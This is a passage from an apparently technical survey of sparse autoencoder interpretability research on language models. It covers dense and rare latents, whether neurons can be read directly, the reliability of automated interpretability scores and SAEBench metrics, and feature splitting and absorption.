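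#### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Context latents occur mainly in the middle layers and fire on long stretches of text, but the topic they fire on changes from one text to another. One pair of opposite latents at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

The steering test began with a text of at least 400 tokens. The researchers noted the phrases that activated each latent in a pair, then had Gemma continue the text three times, once normally and once steered towards each latent. A second language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled. For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in the verdict were in the intended direction, compared with about half expected by chance.

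The judge then compared the continuations with phrases from other texts on which the same latents had fired. For the 11 pairs reported, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses these directions as registers that hold whatever the current topic is. They can't rule out a single abstract meaning that neither they nor the judge could put into words.

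If the register explanation is right, it also counts against judging a dictionary one latent at a time, because the latents it describes would serve a clear function in the model and still fail any test that requires a latent to have the same meaning everywhere.

#### The dense latents that remain unexplained

These classes account for less than half of the dense latents the researchers examined, and a latent can pass a test for membership in a class and still be unexplained. The title "Features, Not Bugs" is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one latent.

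In the workshop paper, SAEs trained from different random starting points learned the same dense subspace but different individual dense latents. Sparsity normally helps an SAE find the right directions, because the wrong ones need more latents per token. But if two features are active on every token, any two suitable directions in the plane they span can reconstruct both with the same number of latents, so sparsity does little to favor the true ones. The subspace can therefore be a real property of the language model while the latents that cover it are partly arbitrary.

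Dense latents also make L0 harder to compare between dictionaries. If 21 latents are a fifth of the dense ones in the last layer, there are about 105 dense latents, and on average at least ten of them fire on each token. These alone would use up a target L0 of 10, so a dictionary with that target has to represent this part of the activations differently or leave some of it out.

### Rare latents without a meaning

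Density is not a good guide to whether a latent is interpretable. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that each fired on about one token in ten million, and almost none of them were interpretable. Their more typical latents, which fired more often, were much easier to understand.

This problem can't be detected from L0. A thousand such latents would fill about a quarter of a 4,096-latent dictionary but add only 0.0001 to its L0. They are also hard to examine, because a search through ten million tokens would find about one example of each, and even the 8 billion activation vectors used in training would contain only about 800 of each.

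Latents in the ultra-rare cluster do little harm to someone reading a list of active latents, because they almost never appear in it. They matter more to someone who wants a complete catalogue of what a model represents, or who reports the share of a dictionary's latents that are interpretable. Including the cluster can change that share a lot without changing the description of a typical token.

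### Penalties on frequent latents

Many developers have treated frequent latents as defects. TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries tend to have more latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens than older Gated dictionaries do, and the frequent latents in JumpReLU dictionaries tend to be less interpretable than the others. Llama Scope sets a limit on frequent latents.

An ordinary L0 penalty doesn't discourage high-frequency latents, because it adds the same amount to the loss for every firing, whichever latent fires. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, Google DeepMind, 2025) therefore added a penalty that depends on how firings are distributed among latents. This made the dictionary easier to interpret but reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

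A penalty on the sum of squared densities, $\sum_i p_i^2$, for example, would favour ten latents that each fire on 5% of tokens over one latent that fires on half of them, even if the language model represents a single dense feature. Both arrangements contribute 0.5 to L0, but the ten latents add 0.025 to the sum and the single latent adds 0.25.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the frequent latents might be directions in a real dense subspace, and that splitting them could move the dictionary "further away from capturing the features of the model" while its interpretability scores improved. The commenter also saw no principled reason to care about the spread of densities.

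Sun and colleagues' results support the objection for position latents. If an SAE replaced "early in the sentence" with "early in a sentence about law", "early in a sentence of dialogue" and so on, each replacement might be easier to recognise from examples, but no single latent would capture the model's general representation of position. The penalty is easier to defend for a dense latent that is only a noisy sum of sparse features, because splitting it could recover those features. It is hard to tell whether the average gain in readability makes a dictionary more accurate without knowing which kind of dense latent is more common.

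The measured gain from removing dense latents may also depend on how one averages. These latents are less than 1% of the dictionary at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, so removing them can hardly change the mean score over all latents. But they make up a much larger share of the latents active on a typical token, so removing them could greatly help someone who inspects that token.

Another option is to reserve part of the autoencoder for the dense subspace, as Sun and colleagues suggest for future designs. L0 would then count only the remaining latents, so it would no longer mix position and confidence signals with sparse concepts. It still couldn't show whether the remaining latents were interpretable.

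### Ordinary neurons as readable units

Judging units one at a time also means reconsidering neurons. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. When Bricken and colleagues had people rate the neurons of their one-layer model, the median score was 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about what the neuron did.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misjudged neural networks. His team audited neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", much as an SAE uses two latents for a quantity that can be positive or negative. The team estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

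Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron that first detected "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and warns against relying on a single score. Still, the gap between 90% and a median score of zero is far too large for a generous definition alone to explain. The newer work also uses better tools and larger models, which may explain much of the gap.

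In a separate study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" on two seemingly unrelated kinds of prompt, about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention the name.

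The initial-letter latents in Gemma are hard to recognise for the same reason, so some units that researchers have called uninterpretable may only look that way when judged by their inputs. But contributing two concepts at once is a narrow definition of polysemanticity. A neuron that fires for several unrelated reasons and adds the same thing each time would not count as polysemantic, although someone who uses its firing to guess what a text is about could still guess wrong.

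Descriptions of neurons can also predict their behaviour. In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents study and describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With these descriptions, a judge model could tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Random texts are an easy comparison, because most have nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the judge simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the neuron with the simulated values restored 73% of the recoverable performance lost by removing it. Tigges and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

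### How many neurons a token needs

Readable neurons would be strong evidence against using a low count as the test, because many more neurons than SAE latents are active on each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its blocks of neurons, called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. That leaves 320 of 4,096 neurons active per layer, as many as there are active latents in the less sparse SAEs.

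The model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which the experiment left untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, calculates that the experiment kept about 18% of active neurons when the shared expert is included. The post also tests 23 open models to see how many neurons each needs to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

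Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needed about 4,600 neurons per layer, compared with a target of 10 to 150 latents in Gemma Scope 2. The comparison is rough, because the neurons have to preserve the model's predictions across all layers at once, whereas researchers usually test an SAE at one layer and often accept a larger loss.

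If Cammarata's estimate holds for these models, thousands of individually readable units can be active in a single layer. Nobody could read them all, so the number of active units still matters for the reader's workload, even if it is a poor guide to whether each unit has a meaning.

Explaining how a model answers a particular question usually takes far fewer units than the total number active. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the neurons responsible for particular behaviours and found that about 100 were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. They conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. For circuit tracing, the relevant count is therefore the number of units that affect the answer.

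### Whether a learned dictionary is still necessary

The case for a dictionary is weakest for MLP layers, which contain the neurons. If most neurons in modern models have one main function, a dictionary for the same layer needs some advantage over them, such as fewer active features per token or cleaner units, to justify its reconstruction error.

Unlike the MLP layers, the residual stream has no neurons of its own, and by the last layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, its few thousand dimensions carry the output of over a million neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs much more compression. This is an argument about how networks probably work,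 not a measurement of these models. If it is right, readable neurons and useful SAEs can coexist, since most of the dictionaries discussed so far work on the residual stream.

One could also try to describe the residual stream by listing the neurons that contributed to it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes this more plausible. However, the list would grow with every layer and leave out what the attention layers add. If many neurons contribute to a single concept, a dictionary could represent the same information with one latent.

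Neurons have the practical advantage of needing no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs have had similar trouble with detection. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped to recognise harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training, and found that simple classifiers on the raw activations did better.

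## What automated interpretability scores show about sparsity

If latents became unreadable above some L0, a plot of readability against L0 should show that threshold. Checking thousands of latents by hand is too slow, so researchers have language models write and test the descriptions. In these studies, the scores generally fall gradually as L0 rises, but the method could not detect some kinds of threshold.

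### How a latent gets its score

The version that Karvonen and colleagues use in *SAEBench* is typical:

1. Run the language model and the SAE on about two million tokens of text, in passages of 128 tokens, and record where the latent fires.
2. Pick the passages with the strongest firings, then draw some more at random, with stronger firings more likely to come up.
3. Mark the tokens on which the latent fired and have a language model write a short description of what they have in common.
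4. Put together a test of 14 unmarked passages. Two contain some of the strongest firings, two come from the weighted draw, and ten are random.
5. Give a second model, the judge, the description and the shuffled passages, and ask which ones activate the latent.

The latent's score is the share of passages the judge gets right. The dictionary's score is the average over 1,000 randomly chosen latents that aren't dead. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such judgements correlated with people's.

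A judge that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71, if none of the ten random passages activates the latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't, so the same judge would get 0.50. A score of 0.80 is therefore much less impressive on the 14-passage test than on the 100-passage one.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

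Gao and colleagues point out that the description "stop" can get a high automated score for a unit that fires only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description has perfect recall but poor precision. Suppose that one passage in 1,000 contains "stop", and that "don't" or "can't" comes before it in a fifth of those. The precision is then only 20%. But if the judge sees four passages where the unit fires and ten random ones, the random ones will include a misleading "stop" less than 1% of the time, so the judge will nearly always classify all 14 correctly.

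Gao and colleagues add that this failure gets worse as latents become sparser and more specific. This affects comparisons across L0, because at a fixed width a lower L0 means rarer latents on average, and a random passage is less likely to test the limits of a rarer latent's description. This alone could explain some of the advantage of sparse dictionaries. The remedy is to test descriptions on near misses, such as "bus stop", and Lamsiyah and colleagues count a description as well supported only if it holds up on them.

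Descriptions can also be too narrow. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If the description mentions only Socrates and the test passages are all random, they will probably contain neither, and the description will look perfect.

*SAEBench* avoids this extreme by always including four activating passages, but it still penalises the mistake lightly. If two of the four are about Los Angeles, the judge misses those two and gets 12 out of 14, or 0.86. This is slightly above the average of 0.84 that Chanin measured for a public dictionary of about 65,000 latents. A polysemantic latent can therefore score like a typical good one even when its description leaves out half its meaning.

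### Scores at different values of L0

Comparisons across L0 have to hold the width fixed, because Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability scores generally rise as dictionaries get wider. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* holds it at 65,536 and uses the *SAEBench* test. Ordinary TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries tended to score lower when trained with 128 active latents than with 32, but the HierarchicalTopK dictionary scored almost the same at both settings.

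A fourfold increase in L0 lowers the score under two training methods but hardly affects it under the third, HierarchicalTopK. This suggests that 128 active latents are not inherently too many for each one to have a describable meaning. Two L0 settings are also too few to tell whether the score falls gradually or drops at a threshold.

*SAEBench* covers many more settings, with L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a lower L0 "often helps human interpretability", but they don't name a value at which scores collapse. They note that earlier work found the most interpretable latents at an L0 between 20 and 200. That range is too wide to settle a disagreement over whether L0 should be 50 or 200.

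Gao and colleagues' token-pattern descriptions show the same tendency. The closest thing to a break appears at $k = 512$, far above the values in dispute.

Part of the slope may come from the test itself. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the average latent fires 0.06 times per 128-token passage when 32 latents are active per token, and 0.25 times when 128 are. If firings were spread evenly, a given latent would fire in about 6% of random passages in the first case and 22% in the second, or fewer than one and about two of the ten random passages in a test. These extra firings are often weak and hard to predict, so the judge's task is harder at the higher L0 even if the latents are just as coherent.

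The HierarchicalTopK dictionary also has 128 active latents per token, yet its score barely falls, which seems to count against this explanation. But *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* also found that this dictionary's latents fire less often than those of ordinary dictionaries. Since the total number of firings is the same, a smaller group of frequent latents must account for more of them. A random sample would contain mostly the rarer latents, for which the test is easier. Comparing only latents with similar activation densities could separate the two explanations.

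*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* acknowledges that automated scores are stand-ins for human judgement and calls for user studies. People might react to a higher L0 differently than a language model that judges one latent at a time. The automated test doesn't include the task of reading 128 descriptions together.

### Whether a threshold would be visible

To measure the noise in the scores, Chanin tested the same public dictionary, from Gemma Scope, five times with different random seeds. The average was 0.839 and the standard deviation was 0.004. Two dictionaries with one score each need to differ by about

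$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$$

before the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. The factor of 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Much of the noise comes from the choice of latents. When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation fell to 0.002.

A threshold is harder to detect than a difference. *SAEBench* aims for L0 values that double each time, such as 40, 80 and 160. If the score $s$ falls by the same amount with each doubling, the quantity

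$$\Delta = s(40) - 2\,s(80) + s(160)$$

is zero, and a sudden drop after 80 makes it negative. But $\Delta$ combines three noisy scores and counts one of them twice, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{6} \times 0.004$, or about 0.010. By the same standard as before, the drop after 80 would have to be about 0.027 larger than the drop before it. Even then, the data would only place the threshold somewhere between 80 and 160.

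This calculation understates the noise, because it covers only the variation from rescoring a finished dictionary, and training a new one adds more. Chanin trained four dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with $k$ at 50 or 100. The spread of interpretability scores between these dictionaries was only 1.8 times as large as the random variation between checkpoints of the same dictionary. For reconstruction error, the ratio was 14.2. The interpretability score does improve steadily over training, so it carries some information.

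More scoring runs would reduce the noise, but the score still wouldn't test the decoder, because the judge only predicts when a latent fires, and that depends entirely on the encoder. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope dictionary, so that every latent fired exactly as before but added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. The interpretability score stayed at 0.790, while the score on RAVEL, which tests editing single facts, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

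The interpretability score could therefore miss the feature mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to a low L0. A latent for French poetry whose direction has a small negative Harry Potter component might still fire only on French poetry, so its description would score well. If the mixing also affects the encoder, the latent may fire on a specific combination of concepts, which is also easy to describe. Scores that keep improving as L0 falls are compatible with their claim that very sparse dictionaries have learned the wrong latents, but they aren't evidence for it, because latents that really were cleaner would produce the same curve.

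### Averages over latents and averages over firings

An average score over all latents also gives little information about the latents active on a typical token. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 latents and an L0 of 200, and 100 of its latents each fire on half of all tokens. Those 100 account for 50 of the 200 latents active on an average token, a quarter of what a reader sees, but they are only 0.3% of the dictionary, so their scores barely affect the average.

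Suppose that the 100 dense latents score 0.60 and all the others 0.85. The usual average gives every latent the same weight, whereas someone reading lists of active latents meets each one in proportion to its density $p_i$:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i \approx 0.849, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{list}} = \frac{1}{L_0}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i s_i \approx 0.79$$

The dense latents lower the usual average by less than 0.001, far below the smallest difference the test can detect, but they lower the average over firings by 0.06. A random sample of 1,000 latents would contain about three dense ones, and more than half of all samples of 200 would contain none. If the number of dense latents rose sharply at some L0, the usual score could fail to show it at all.

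Weighting by density wouldn't be enough, because very dense patterns can be trivial to predict. The description "fires on almost everything" is 99% accurate for a latent that fires on 99% of tokens. When the judge scores whole passages, prediction becomes trivial at much lower densities. A latent that fires on half of all tokens will fire somewhere in practically every 128-token passage, so if any firing counts, a judge that always answers "yes" gets nearly full marks. The 100 latents in the example could then score close to 1 while their meaning remained unknown. A fair test would have to make the judge predict which tokens in a passage activate each latent, or how strongly.

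Zhang and Wang's method tests whether a description predicts how strongly a latent fires. The judge sees three passages, in which the latent has low, medium and high activation relative to its usual range, and has to put them in order using only the description. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. Zhang and Wang checked the method on 80 synthetic latents by comparing a correct description of each with one that swapped the medium and high levels. Their method preferred the correct description in all 80 cases, while tests that only check whether a latent fires preferred it in at most 22.

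They applied this to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs, and sorted each dictionary's latents by dominance. A latent's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|f_i(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{j} |f_j(\mathbf{x})|}$$

and they averaged this over tokens. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently firing latents supplied 7.8% of all activation, and in some dictionaries they supplied more than 30%. The judge ordered all three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for latents in the most dominant quarter and 64.1% of the time for the rest. About 65% of the dictionaries showed a gap in this direction.

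Zhang and Wang call this hidden polysemanticity, a strong term for a gap of 2.3 percentage points. Even if the most dominant quarter supplied all the activation, weighting by dominance would lower the average by less than two points. A latent that responds to one clear concept, but at strengths that are hard to predict, would also do badly on this test without being polysemantic. But the gap persisted when they matched latents by firing frequency and when they used different language models to write and judge the descriptions. The most dominant latents also did worse in synthetic dictionaries, where they could check firings against known concepts without a judge.

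A quarter of the dictionary is also a very coarse group. In the example above, it would contain 8,192 latents, and the 100 dense ones would be about 1% of them. The gap could be much larger for the latents that a reader sees most often.

In sparser dictionaries, a few latents generally supplied a larger share of the activation. This held for 17 of 18 combinations of width and training method in SAEs for GPT-2 small. Some of this is expected, because ten latents that fire on every token with average strength supply 5% of the activation when L0 is 200 and 50% when it is 20. Zhang and Wang suggest that a stronger sparsity constraint may mainly stop the less dominant latents from firing, so that a few dominant ones account for more of the activation. In that case, the least readable latents might make up a larger share of the shorter list of active latents.

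The most dominant quarter did about five to six points worse in TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, but not in Gated or JumpReLU ones. Zhang and Wang suspect that the Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries didn't show this gap because their settings happened to produce a high L0. They didn't separate the effect of L0 from that of the training method, so this is only a guess.

### Random models and random dictionaries

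High scores mean less if a dictionary can get them without learning anything about the model. One control replaces the language model with an untrained copy. In an early test of this kind by Bricken and colleagues, the random model's latents scored higher than the trained model's. Heap and colleagues later examined randomly initialised transformers more systematically. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues' summary, aggregate scores were similar for trained and untrained models in several settings, so the scores need not reflect anything a model has learned. Text has structure of its own, and a random network can preserve some of it.

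Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on layer 10 of Pythia-1B. Latents from the trained model had only slightly higher interpretability scores than latents from the untrained one, and both scored far higher than individual activation values. Sparse probing separated the two models much more clearly. Some of that gap comes from the models rather than their latents, since classifiers using the full activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one.

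Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary dictionaries of 73,728 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder keeps its random initial directions and only the encoder learns. In the second, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. In the third, the encoder keeps its random directions, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160.

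| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Each score comes from a single run with 200 latents. When Chanin used samples of 200 in a similar test, repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be noise.

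The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because each soft-frozen latent can still learn a substantial part of a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these latents can't align with real features, since a random direction has almost no chance of having a cosine similarity of 0.8 with any particular feature. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a feature at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Each latent's encoder is also unconstrained, and the interpretability score depends only on the encoder.

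The frozen encoder is a better control for this score because its latents have random firing patterns. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where always answering "no" gives 0.5. Chanin's results are similar. A fully random dictionary with the same L0 as a Gemma Scope dictionary scored 0.694, roughly what a judge would get on Chanin's test by always answering "no", while the original scored 0.790. Automated scores can therefore distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones, but they can't show that a latent's direction matches anything in the model.

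We would learn more about sparsity from these controls if someone ran them at every L0. An L0 at which trained dictionaries began to score clearly higher than random ones would be a much better candidate for a threshold than a bend in the raw score. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries at five values of L0 from 80 to 320, but scored interpretability only at 160. In sparse probing, which they ran at all five values, the restricted versions stayed within 0.07 of the trained dictionaries, so no L0 in that range stands out as the point where learned directions start to matter.

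Their synthetic experiment more directly challenges the idea of a correct L0. They generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, although all three designs explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

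Setting L0 to its true value is therefore not enough to recover the features, even when the width is also right. The experiment had 32 times as many features as dimensions, which made the problem harder than the ones on which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's dictionaries succeeded, but language models may well have many more features than dimensions too. The features were also independent, so the experiment doesn't test Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument about correlated features.

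### How far the benchmark's other scores can be trusted

Automated interpretability can't settle the question, so the other *SAEBench* scores matter more. Chanin's audit finds that they differ greatly in reliability. It measures how much each score varies when scoring is repeated, how well it distinguishes four different dictionaries, and how well it agrees with the truth on synthetic data. The table's last column gives the rank correlation between each score and how closely the latents' directions match the true features.

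| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Spread between dictionaries relative to noise | Correlation with true directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 | 5.4 to 6.6 | not tested separately |
| Sparse probing, original 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 | 4.2 | 0.70 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | 2.6 | no test possible |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 1.8 | no test possible |
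| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 3.5 to 3.9 | 0.65 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | 1.1 to 1.6 | −0.03 |

Automated interpretability has no entry in the last column because synthetic features have no text to describe. Researchers therefore can't use synthetic features to check whether a dictionary with a better score has found more of the true features.

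Chanin advises against using the last two measures. For targeted probe perturbation, Karvonen and colleagues focus on the setting with 20 latents removed. The public dictionary averaged 0.045 in that setting, but two scores would have to differ by about 0.063 for the difference to be reliable. With 50 or more latents removed, the scores of all four dictionaries got worse as training went on.

Chanin built a perfect dictionary for the synthetic data, and it scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. With 500 latents removed, dictionaries with better directions tended to get lower scores.

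This weakens part of the case for a task-dependent L0, since targeted probe perturbation was one of the two measures on which scores were best at an L0 above 400. The other, RAVEL, is much more repeatable, but Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.78 on it at an L0 of 320, higher than the fully trained one. A high L0 seems to raise RAVEL scores even when training can only partly adjust the directions, so better scores at a high L0 may have little to do with cleaner latents.

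Sparse probing performs best, especially with 113 datasets instead of five. The larger version also sets the strength of each classifier's regularisation by cross-validation, so the results depend less on how the researcher configures the classifiers. Using more datasets helps when the dictionaries being compared are similar. Chanin trained four closely related Matryoshka dictionaries from three random seeds each, and a different dictionary scored highest for each seed on the original single-latent test. The larger version could detect small differences between them, though not always reliably. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used more than 100 probing tasks to support their figure of about 200 for Gemma-2-2B, so the measurements behind that figure are more reliable than those behind the slope in interpretability scores.

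Like the interpretability score, the probing score didn't change when Chanin shuffled the decoder, so it can't directly detect mixed directions. It also stops distinguishing between good dictionaries. With 16 latents per classifier, nearly every trained dictionary identified single synthetic features with more than 99% accuracy, while their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When features fired more often in the synthetic data, classifiers could use correlated latents to identify some features that the dictionary was too small to include, so a good probing score doesn't prove that a dictionary has a latent for the concept.

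## What feature splitting and absorption show about very sparse dictionaries

A description such as "starts with S" can fit nearly every firing of a latent without revealing the words on which the latent should fire but doesn't. Automated interpretability scoring rarely detects these gaps when it tests whole passages, because a 128-token passage containing "snake" almost certainly contains other words that begin with S. Lowering L0 gives a shorter list of latents to read, but those latents may simply be narrower, and some have exceptions that nobody would guess from their labels.

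Latents become narrower in two main ways. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on inputs where certain specific latents fire.

### One family of latents at three widths

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same one-layer language model. The smallest has a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. This latent seems to fire on every token of such strings. The middle dictionary has three base64 latents. One fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern at first, but the researchers found that it responds to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. Their first clue was the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. The largest dictionary has many more base64 latents.

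The split between letters and digits reflects a difference the model can use to predict the next token. The tokenizer would have merged two consecutive digits into a single token, so the token after a digit is probably not another digit. Accordingly, the latent for digits gives much less support to digits as the next token.

As dictionaries get larger, latents can merge as well as split, so they don't always divide neatly into subtypes. Three latents for technical writing in the smallest dictionary do both, and the largest dictionary has separate latents for "the" in machine learning, abstract algebra and gravitational physics.

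Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary represents the same features less specifically. If so, a narrow dictionary summarizes a wide one, and finding the correct number of latents matters less than it might seem. The conjecture also explains why small dictionaries contain odd latents that fire on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. Larger dictionaries instead have many latents for "P" in different contexts.

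### How absorption saves an active latent

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" by a direction $\mathbf{s}$ and "snake" by a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{n}$. The token "snake" has the activation $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{n}$, so an SAE with one latent for each feature needs two active latents to reconstruct it. If the "snake" latent's direction were $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{n}$ instead, that latent could reconstruct the activation by itself, and the "starts with S" latent could stay inactive. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second uses one fewer active latent.

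Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that an L1 penalty favours the second version. They let a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 set how much of the letter the "snake" latent takes over:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Value on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent | $\mathbf{s} - \delta\mathbf{n}$ | $\mathbf{s}$ | $1 - \delta$ |
| "Snake" latent | $\mathbf{n}$ | $\mathbf{n} + \delta\mathbf{s}$ | $1$ |

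The two values multiplied by their decoder directions always add up to $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{n}$, so the reconstruction error is zero. The L1 penalty on the token is $2 - \delta$, which is lowest when absorption is complete.

The proof allows the "snake" latent's decoder direction to grow longer than one, which many SAEs prevent or penalise. With directions of length one, the penalty becomes $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still falls steadily, from 2 to about 1.41, as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds but the reduction is smaller. Partial absorption does not reduce a penalty on the number of active latents in this example, because the count drops from two to one only at $\delta = 1$.

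Absorbing a feature into one word's latent barely lowers the average number of active latents, but the same can be done for every word that has its own latent. A "snake" latent could also absorb "noun" and "animal", reducing four active latents to one.

The effect also appeared in a toy model with four features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. The stated frequencies give a true L0 of 0.40, but absorption lowers the SAE's L0 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its inputs just as accurately with fewer active latents than active features, which complicates the idea that the true L0 is the right target.

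Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$, trained on 12 features. Based on the feature frequencies, an average of 2.14 features were active at a time, slightly more than the SAE could represent with separate latents. Absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. The experiment doesn't show whether absorption would occur at the true L0, where separate latents would reconstruct the data just as well. But no SAE fully reconstructs a language model's activations, so a latent saved on one feature can always be used for another.

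When the general feature varied in strength, absorption was only partial. The general latent activated at 0.22 when both features were at full strength, and did not activate when the general feature dropped to 0.75. A weak activation can therefore be a real occurrence of a feature that another latent mostly represents, and someone who ignores weak activations to avoid false positives will miss it.

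### Finding absorption with first letters

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues needed a feature with known correct answers. They chose the first letter of a word, which Gemma-2-2B can name reliably when prompted with a few examples. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier for each letter on the model's activations.
2. Find the SAE latents that best identify the letter. A second latent counts as part of a split, and not as a gap, if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
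3. Collect the words that the classifier gets right but on which all of those latents are silent.
4. Estimate how much each active latent on such a word contributes to the model's naming the correct letter.
5. Count the word as a case of absorption if one latent contributes far more than any other and its direction contains some of the classifier's direction for that letter.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the classifier gets right.

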